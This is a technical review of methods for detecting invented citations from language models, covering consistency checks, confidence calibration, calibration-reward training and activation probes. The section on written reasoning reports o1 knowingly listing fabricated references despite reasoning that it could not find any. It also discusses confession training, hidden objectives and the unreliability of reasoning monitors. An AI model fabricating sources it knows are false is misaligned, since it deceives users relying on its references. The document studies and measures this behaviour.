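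A model can even repeat a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly in six out of six attempts. When they put the same questions in a different setting, the model got some of them wrong. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in another, two students, Alice and Bob, prepare for a test. They measured the model's certainty about the wrong answers in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of that threshold.

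The trivia questions on which Mistral, one of the models, was certain and wrong overlapped between the two settings more than chance would predict. Of the cases from the two settings combined, 28% appeared in both, compared with 5% for random selections of errors. Certainty here is the probability of the answer's first token. Training to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of the original model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

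A follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, reports a similar range of 9% to 43%. It sorts errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can produce the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Can't produce it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Repeated questions can catch the errors in the right-hand column but tend to miss those in the left. The 10–40% and 9–43% ranges both apply to the top-left cell. The invented textbook belongs in the bottom-left cell, because there was no right answer for GPT-4 to produce. The ranges therefore don't measure how often a model repeats an invented citation.

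Of the 120 titles checked by hand, 60 were invented. Two of these had perfect indirect scores, and both closely resembled real titles. One was "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", and the nearest real book is *Enterprise Modeling with 4EM*. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but the result suggests that invented titles that combine real ones are the most likely to pass this check.

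Agrawal and colleagues suggest asking for the year or the venue, which might help because these are harder to guess from the title than the authors are. But even for a real work, correct answers could disagree, since a paper may appear first as a preprint and later in a journal, and a textbook like Hillier and Lieberman's has many editions.

### Agreement between runs and between models

A checker can also repeat the original request and see which references appear again. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* compared titles this way across three runs of each prompt and across ten models.

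| Where the title appeared | Share matching a real work |
|---|---|
| One of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| Two or three runs of the same model | 88.9% |
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

These differences are very large, but the audit probably exaggerates them. It compared titles as strings, so a real work with a garbled title would usually count as appearing only once. The audit probably misclassified many such works as hallucinated, so the true share of real works among the titles that appeared once is likely higher than 16.5% or 28.6%. If the table includes the prompts that supplied a list of papers, different models will also have agreed on real papers because the prompt named them.

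The audit is also unclear about the effect of requiring more models. Besides the 95.6% for three or more, it reports 91.8% for three, 92.1% for four and 97% for five or more. These figures are consistent if most of the titles cited by at least three models were cited by at least five.

Filtering by agreement loses many references. For most pairs of models, the titles that both produced made up 15% to 25% of all the titles that either produced. At 20%, two models that list 100 titles each share only 33, so a user who keeps only the shared titles discards two thirds of each list. The shared titles will tend to be famous, because models mostly recall works with many citations. Filtering this way is fine for a list of classics but bad for a literature review of a narrow subject.

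Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models come from the same developer, because they may have learned from much of the same text. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 9% to 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and any other model.

Even unrelated models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

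A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting does not identify which one.

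Multiple-choice tests overstate how often different models would invent the same citation, because they offer only a few wrong answers and the question setter usually makes one of them tempting. There are far more ways to invent a title. On the open-ended questions that Tan and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B consistently made. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots about a dissertation, the chatbots gave three different titles.

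Different models are most likely to invent the same thing when their training text leads them to the same answer. Any model that has learned the operations research textbook could attribute the longer, invented title to Hillier and Lieberman, so a second model asked who wrote that book would appear to confirm that it exists. Different models can also learn the same falsehood, such as a common misconception or a published fabricated reference, from the same source. It is better to ask the second model for references on the topic without showing it the first model's list. It might still suggest the invented title, but it would have to come up with the title as well as a plausible pair of authors.

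### Real works that look uncertain

The opposite error affects real but obscure works. In the hand-checked sample, 8 of ChatGPT's 30 real titles and 2 of GPT-4's had an indirect score of zero. ChatGPT produced the title of a real book, *Handbook of Imaging Materials*, but could not name its authors consistently. A title can appear many times in catalogues and reference lists without the full list of authors, so a model may learn the title but not who wrote the work.

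Even a well-known paper can fail this check. "Deep Learning for Computer Vision: A Brief Review" exists, but GPT-4's answers about its authors had an overlap of only 0.08. The title is so generic that many researchers in the field would be plausible authors. Long author lists cause a similar problem, because a model that has learned only the first author may invent different co-authors in each session.

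An indirect query measures how firmly the model has learned who wrote a work, not whether the work exists. The model may have learned as little about a rare paper as about an invented one, and its answers about the two will then vary in much the same way. More samples would measure that variation more precisely but wouldn't show which paper is real. A user who discards every uncertain reference will therefore lose recent and specialised work first, which is often what a literature search is meant to find. Looking up the uncertain titles in a database would recover many of these works.

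## Asking the model how sure it is

Checking one bibliography by repeated questions can take hundreds of extra answers. Getting one number for each reference, such as a 90% chance that the work exists, and looking up only the doubtful ones would take far less work. To get this number, a checker can use the probabilities the model gave to the words of the reference, show the model the reference again and read the probability it gives to "true", or ask it to state its confidence.

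### Three sources of confidence

The probability a model gives a whole string is the product of the probabilities it gives the string's tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the token probabilities, but commercial services often withhold them.

The probability a model gives a string can differ from the probability that the string is true, partly because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". If a model gave 50% to one and 40% to the other, it would be 90% sure that the answer was Washington, but neither string's probability would show this. Requests for references widen the gap because they have many right answers. A model asked for a book on operations research might choose among a hundred real ones,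 so each could have a probability of about 1% even if the model had learned all of them perfectly.

A false reference can also consist mostly of predictable words. Suppose the invented title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and its author names take ten tokens. The model gives nine of them a probability of 95% and the tenth, "and", where the title departs from the real one, only 5%. The average is 86%, which looks reassuring. The product is only 3%, but a real title with one unusual word would get the same score. Journal names also inflate the average. After "Journal of Synchrotron", the word "Radiation" is almost certain whether or not the article exists.

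Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that writes out its reasoning first usually settles on an answer while reasoning. The final answer mostly repeats what the model has already written, so its probabilities are high even if the reasoning was wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the phrasing problem by asking about the finished answer. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). This resembles the yes-or-no questions about titles that Agrawal and colleagues used, but the checker reads a probability from one reply instead of counting the yeses in ten.

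The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, missing words in stories and programming. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on short questions.

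All the models were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own. This suggests that a model may be poor at detecting references it has invented, because it tends to generate titles that it also rates as plausible. The models were also biased against "none of the above", which would be the right answer to a question about who wrote a book that doesn't exist.

The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which can be done with any chatbot. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this number is only more generated text, because models learn how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. The number could still be useful, but someone has to test such numbers against known answers before relying on them.

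The wording of the request matters too. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) had each model write roughly 12,000 computer science references from memory, and authors were the least accurate field for every model. A single confidence score for a whole reference may therefore cover both a reliable title and a doubtful author list. The invented textbook has the opposite fault, so a checker should ask the model whether a book with this exact title by these authors exists.

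### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. A reliability diagram groups claims with similar confidence and plots each group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share that are true on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

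Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share true in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n is the number of claims and n_b the number in group b. The Brier score does without groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence q in a claim and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = average of (q − y)²

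Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model generates 100 references, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 70 are real. All 100 have the same confidence, so they form a single group and the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Each real reference adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score and each invented one adds 0.9² = 0.81, which gives (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. The table compares this with two other models that generated the same list.

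| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every reference | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every reference | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the real ones, 80% for the invented ones | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1 |

A model that gives every reference 70% is perfectly calibrated on this list, but its numbers don't help find the 30 fabricated references. The model in the last row has the worst calibration, yet a user who looked up every reference it rated below 85% would check all 30 fabricated ones and no real ones. Finding fabrications depends on this ability to separate real references from fabricated ones, which is called discrimination and is measured by the AUC. Calibration is still useful for deciding whether a reference is safe enough to use without a lookup. The Brier score reflects both, which is why the last row has the best score despite its poor calibration.

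ECE also depends on the choice of groups. If 80% and 90% were in the same group, the ECE in the last row would drop from 0.31 to 0.17 with no change in the model's stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure partly for this reason.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared all three sources of confidence on trivia questions, using Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It also measured agreement among repeated answers.

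| Source of confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.316 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.369 | 0.59 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.346 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.82 |

The token probabilities were badly calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did. They would probably do worse on references than on trivia questions, which have one right answer, usually a short one.

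### Recalibration on labelled data

If a model is consistently overconfident, a checker can correct its stated confidence afterwards. For example, if the checker looks up a few hundred of the model's references and finds that 70% of those stated at 90% confidence exist, they can treat later statements of 90% as 70%. A common form of correction is temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a constant called the temperature, chosen using the labelled examples. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer to an even split.

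Kadavath and colleagues tried this on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The model's probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On a yes-or-no question, that temperature turns 90% into about 71%, which is almost exactly the correction needed for the list of 100 references.

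Temperature scaling can't improve discrimination on such questions, because it keeps all claims in the same order. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every claim, scaling will change it to 71% for every claim. Recalibration would therefore help the token probabilities in the table, which have an AUC of 0.78, more than it would help the stated numbers.

The correction can also fail when the subject changes. In the ten-model audit of references described earlier, about 73% of references in AI passed the strict match with a database, but only 50% did in structural engineering. If a model stated 90% confidence in both fields, a correction fitted on AI papers would lower this to 73%, and the corrected figure would still be 23 points too high for structural engineering. The same could happen when a user asks for recent papers instead of classics.

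Damani and colleagues trained a second model on labelled answers to predict whether the first model's answers were right. This is a more flexible form of recalibration because the second model also reads the question. The second model's ECE rose from 0.07 on new questions of the same kind to an average of 0.24 across six other sets of questions, and its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

Kadavath and colleagues trained their model to predict, before answering, whether it could answer a question. After training on trivia alone, the predictions had an AUC of 0.86 on trivia but 0.61 on filling in missing words in stories, where the model predicted failure on almost every question. Training on four kinds of task raised the AUC on missing words to 0.85. On maths word problems, which were in neither training set, the model was mostly underconfident after the trivia training but overconfident after the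 broader training. So we can't assume that a model trained this way will err on the cautious side in a new field.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In reinforcement learning, each output gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as a hesitant wrong one.

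Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead rewarded the stated confidence q:

reward = log q if the answer is right, log(1 − q) if it is wrong

Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right. With natural logarithms, the average reward is −0.76 if the model states 90% and −0.61 if it states 70%. In general, the average reward is highest when the stated probability q equals the true chance of being right. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

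The model wrote its answer first and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the training changed only the rating. On trivia questions, the ECE of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Both results were better than those from repeated sampling, and the method adds only one short output per answer. Other small models also improved, though the ECE of Qwen2.5 3B was still 0.15.

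The gains were smaller on questions that have several right answers, which are more like a request for references. On these questions, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08 and the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.69, although elsewhere the paper gives 0.11 and 0.73 for what seems to be the same test. On medical exam questions, without further training, the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, it rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but the ECE did not improve.

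Damani and colleagues wanted to train the answer and the confidence together. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best number to state is q = p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

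The first term is necessary because, with only the calibration term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one would bring this problem back. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues could use the logarithm safely because their training did not change the model's answers.

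The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining facts from supplied paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE on six new sets | AUC on six new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
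| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures in the first row are what a model would get by stating 100% for every answer. RLCR made the stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. But an ECE of 0.21 on new questions is still high, and Damani and colleagues found that the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. On HotpotQA itself, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUC of 0.72.

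Later methods extend the idea. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model attach a confidence to each claim in a long answer. After training those numbers, it rewards the claims themselves:

reward = Σ (z − ε)

Here z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a false one, and ε is a fixed penalty per claim. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is greater than ε, so training doesn't reward padding an answer with doubtful details. This stage excludes the confidence numbers from the update so that the reward for correct claims doesn't distort them. *CalibraRL* (2026), designed for systems that retrieve documents, combines a squared penalty on confidence with a reward for declining to answer. Removing either part lowered the precision and truthfulness of the answers.

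RLCR may be hard to reproduce on other models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B on trivia with a similar reward. In the longest run, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The team had tuned these runs only lightly, so they don't show that the method fails on this model. Training the model to reproduce confidence levels derived from its own activations reduced the ECE to 0.031 on similar questions.

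RLCR and Rewarding Doubt trained models on questions with known answers, not on references. In principle, a lookup could label references as real or invented and supply the same reward. The result would probably depend on the range of fields in the training set, because both methods lost much of their calibration on unfamiliar questions.

### What current models state

The most direct evidence comes from *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which asked models about data protection law in Saudi Arabia and the European Union and recorded how confident they were in the articles they cited. The average confidence in fabricated citations was 0.91. A filter that rejected everything below 0.8 would have let through 91.1% of the fabrications. Correct responses averaged 0.95 and incorrect ones 0.84, but their scores overlapped so much that no threshold could remove the fabrications without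 also rejecting most of the correct answers.

Many of the wrong citations were to an article near the right one, often the one just before or after it. Models also repeatedly cited a few well-known articles for unrelated questions. So some of the citations counted as fabrications in the benchmark are to real provisions that were cited for the wrong question. Models may be less likely to report doubt about these than about a law that doesn't exist.

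*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUCs from 0.28 to 0.36. Flagging the most confident answers instead of the least confident would raise an AUC of 0.28 to 0.72. But this works only if the reversal is stable, and it didn't hold for Llama 3 8B on trivia, where the AUC was slightly above 0.5. Users can't safely rely on stated confidence unless they know whether a given model, on a given subject, states higher confidence in correct answers or in fabrications.

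Larger models do better on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, the wording of famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

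| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| A human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline. Within each generation the larger model did better, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

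Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143, worse than its actual score, so its stated confidence contained information about individual questions. But some of that information may only be about the type of question. A model can do well on this test by stating high confidence for calculations and 25% for the colour of a kiosk. That would not help someone checking a bibliography, who has 20 items of the same type and needs to know which are invented.

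*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge which text a teenager had written, and compared each model's stated confidence when it was right with its confidence when it was wrong. In five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a confidence score was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. Judging an author's age is very different from recalling a book, though, and models' stated confidence may be more accurate for material they have memorised.

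There is also some evidence that a model's confidence can help separate its successes from its failures within a single type of task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It then estimated its chance of success on each. Across the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the estimates had an AUC of 0.714. That is useful for deciding which problem to attempt first, but a reference filter with the same AUC would still miss many fabricated references or flag many real ones.

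Small models are much worse at judging how sure they should be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence did.

Overconfidence also grows as questions get harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the models were underconfident on the easiest tests. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the chance that the guess was close. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated 34.2% on average,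 while the true chance based on life tables was 9.6%.

People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. Models invent references most often for recent and obscure papers, so stated confidence is likely to be most inflated for these, where a checker most needs it to be accurate.

Even the two models that did best in ConfidenceBench are badly calibrated on very hard questions. A copy of Wikipedia's article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level academic questions, lists results from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50%. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, calculates this error from stated confidence and squares the gaps before averaging, so it isn't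 directly comparable with ECE. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from faulty answer keys. An outside review suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

### Written reasoning and confessions

A model's written reasoning can also reveal doubt. OpenAI (2024) checked for deception in o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. According to o1's system card, or safety report, another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and answers for 102,443 responses to artificial prompts and flagged 180 that seemed deceptive. OpenAI classed 43 of these, or 0.04% of all responses, as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that o1 made something up and its reasoning showed signs that it was aware of this.

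In most of these cases, users asked o1 for articles, books, websites or similar sources that it couldn't easily check without internet search. In one, a user who had been discussing detectors asked for papers on the problem. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning suggested that it knew it could not find references. It listed four anyway, beginning with a 2018 article on X-ray optics by Souza and Santos in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*. OpenAI didn't find that article in a quick search.

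The reasoning gives some evidence about intent that the final answer alone doesn't, and software that reads the reasoning could stop such an answer before it reaches the user. But the 43 cases are only about one in 2,400 responses of all kinds, and the system card doesn't report what share of reference requests they represent. It's also uncertain how many cases GPT-4o missed. It had been 92% accurate on a small set of labelled examples, which is little evidence of how many rare cases it would catch among 100,000 ordinary responses.

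This kind of monitoring also misses inventions that leave no trace in the reasoning, such as a plausible title that the model never questions. OpenAI warned that written reasoning might not be fully legible or faithful, and called its accuracy as a record of the model's thinking an open research question. A remark in the reasoning that a reference is made up is therefore a good reason to reject it, but the absence of such a remark is weak evidence that the reference is real. Most people outside the company couldn't check for these remarks, because ChatGPT showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning.

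Two studies give further reason for caution about what models write about themselves. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activations contain a signal about its accuracy that differs from the confidence it states. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal improved its calibration. The study of teenage authors describes the models' explanations of their own judgements as "non-corrective", so asking for an explanation did not reliably correct a wrong answer.

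In OpenAI's work on "confessions" from December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to follow the main answer with a separate report on their own conduct. *Split Personality Training* (2026) says that the training rewarded the confession's honesty separately from the answer's quality, and that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. Lowering the answer's reward whenever the model admitted a fault could teach the model to hide its faults. The low rate of missed cases doesn't show how often the confessions raised false alarms.

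Related methods differ in which weights they train. In self-report fine-tuning, models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and some then also admitted to hidden objectives that researchers had given them. Both this method and confessions change the weights the model uses for ordinary work, which could in theory make its answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training a small add-on to give an honest review and switching it off while the model writes its main answer.

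The main difficulty with using confessions to detect invented references is that the model may not recognize them as invented. In a case like that of Souza and Santos, where the reasoning already showed awareness of the problem, a confession could alert the user. But GPT-4 was so consistent about the invented textbook that it might well have mistakenly reported that the book was real. A general admission that the references came from memory would add nothing to what the user could learn from the empty tool trace.

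## Reading the model's internal activations

A model's report on its own references can be as wrong as the references themselves. Anyone who runs the model can instead look at its activations, the numbers it computes while writing. A small classifier called a probe can read these activations and score every word of an answer with almost no extra computation. Probes detect many invented names and references, but they probably do worst on inventions assembled from familiar parts, such as the operations research textbook.

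### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, typically several thousand, which later layers use to predict the next token. This list is called the activation, or hidden state. A single number usually has no obvious meaning, but the whole list can contain a pattern that differs between real and invented names.

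A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the probe's list of weights, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had w = (0.8, −0.4, 1) and b = −1. Then w·h = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5, and p = sigmoid(2.5 − 1) = sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82, so the probe would give this token an 82% chance of being part of fabricated content.

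A researcher finds w and b by collecting activations from text with labeled fabrications and adjusting both until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This leaves the model unchanged. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication per activation value.

*PARALLAX* (2026) lists more elaborate detectors, including some that measure how much activations change from layer to layer and others that compare activations across several sampled answers.

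### Training a probe on long answers

Most early probes checked short answers to trivia questions. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe for detecting invented entities, such as people, dates, court cases and citations, in long answers that mix true and false details.

They needed text with many fabricated details, so they wrote prompts to elicit as many names, numbers and dates as possible. About 1,000 of these prompts are for references on research topics, 500 are for biographies and 500 are about landmark American court cases. The rest cover subjects ranging from virology to art history. The team used only famous court cases because the models often declined to answer questions about obscure ones.

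Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The team counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. Typical entities were "Justice Scalia", "Fama, 1970" and a journal name with volume and page numbers. Half of the entities were at most five tokens long.

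The probe gives every token a score, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Taking the highest score makes sense because an error often lies in a small part of a phrase. If someone was born in 2001 and the model writes "born in 2002", only the last digit is wrong.

Training has to deal with the same problem, because the label applies to the whole entity. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, therefore has two parts:

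loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss

The token loss compares every token's score with its label, while the entity loss compares only the highest score in each entity with the entity's label. For an invented entity, each score p used in a loss adds −ln p to it. If the entity's four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the token loss is 6.32, because three tokens have low scores, while the entity loss is only 0.11. For a real entity with the same scores, the entity loss would be 2.30, because a single high score is enough for a false alarm.

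During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting the weight from the token loss to the entity loss. The token loss provides a lot of training signal at the start, and the entity loss later lets the probe focus on the most informative token. Tokens inside entities are also weighted ten times as heavily as other tokens, which are far more numerous.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers. Adapters can make the activations easier for the probe to read, but they change what the model writes. When training did not limit these changes in the smaller Llama model, a judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's in only 35.9% of comparisons, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising changes to the model's word probabilities removed this damage and lowered the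 probe's AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

### Detection rates and transfer

The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two main models. LongFact and LongFact++ are the sets of prompts for long answers. The training data contained no HealthBench medical questions or MATH problems.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
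| LongFact++ | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities on LongFact, the probe with adapters caught 72% of hallucinated entities, the linear probe caught 65%, and semantic entropy caught 39%.

The comparison on long answers is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. To score an entity, the team cut the answer off just before it, had the model continue ten times and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. When the next item is a reference, the ten continuations might name ten different real books, which would raise semantic entropy even though none of them is fabricated. The gap was smaller on short answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the simple entropy of the next-token probabilities beat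 the linear probe on TriviaQA, by 0.94 to 0.92. The TriviaQA scores are also inflated for every method, because the team kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

Asking models whether a sentence from their own answer contained a hallucination worked far less well on long answers, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.68. Training the models for this task barely helped. So the activations contain information that the models' replies don't reliably reflect.

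Obeso and colleagues don't report a separate result for citations. Their AUC of 0.93 on LongFact++ covers medical, legal, citation and biography prompts in equal shares. They break down the smaller model's results by type of entity, such as people, dates and organisations, and find little difference. But the software that sorted the entities has no category for a whole reference, so this is only indirect evidence about citations.

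When tested on short answers, a probe trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC below one trained on short answers. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, however much trivia was used. This is a practical drawback because trivia is much easier to label.

Probes also worked on text from other models. The team ran each of five models' answers through the other four and applied probes to the activations of the model processing the text. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on a model's own text. The probe must therefore rely largely on how familiar or plausible the text is to the model processing it, since that model's activations contain no record of how another model produced a name. All the probes did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text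 may include true facts that the smaller model never learned, which the probe then mistakes for fabrications.

### Stopping an answer on a high score

A probe scores tokens as the model writes them, so software can interrupt an answer before the user sees the invention. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped and replied that it didn't know. For Llama 3.3 70B, the reported percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

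| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. Half of the remaining answers were still wrong. For the weakest model, Qwen2.5 7B, only 11.3% of the remaining answers were right. Obeso and colleagues call the approach impractical for now where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. It may be more useful for deciding which references to look up, because a false alarm would then cause an unnecessary search instead of removing a correct answer.

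### How good the labels are

A probe learns to predict whatever labels it is trained on. Another language model produced the labels here, so the team checked them in two ways.

A person independently labelled 50 entities by searching the web and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The team also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

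The missed errors do limited harm in training, because training gives little weight to tokens outside the labelled entities. But testing leaves them out entirely, because the AUC covers only entities that Claude extracted. In the planted test, Claude correctly labelled every altered phrase it extracted, so all of its misses were phrases it never extracted. A probe's AUC doesn't measure whether the probe would have caught those phrases.

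The false alarms matter more. Suppose Claude extracts 1,000 entities, of which 200 are invented. If it flags all 200 but also wrongly flags 15.8% of the 800 real ones, it labels 326 entities as hallucinated, and 126 of those are real. A perfect yes-or-no detector tested against these labels would have an AUC of only 0.81, yet the probe scored 0.90. Either Claude labels ordinary answers more accurately than it labeled the planted test, or inventions are more common than in this example, or the probe has partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes.

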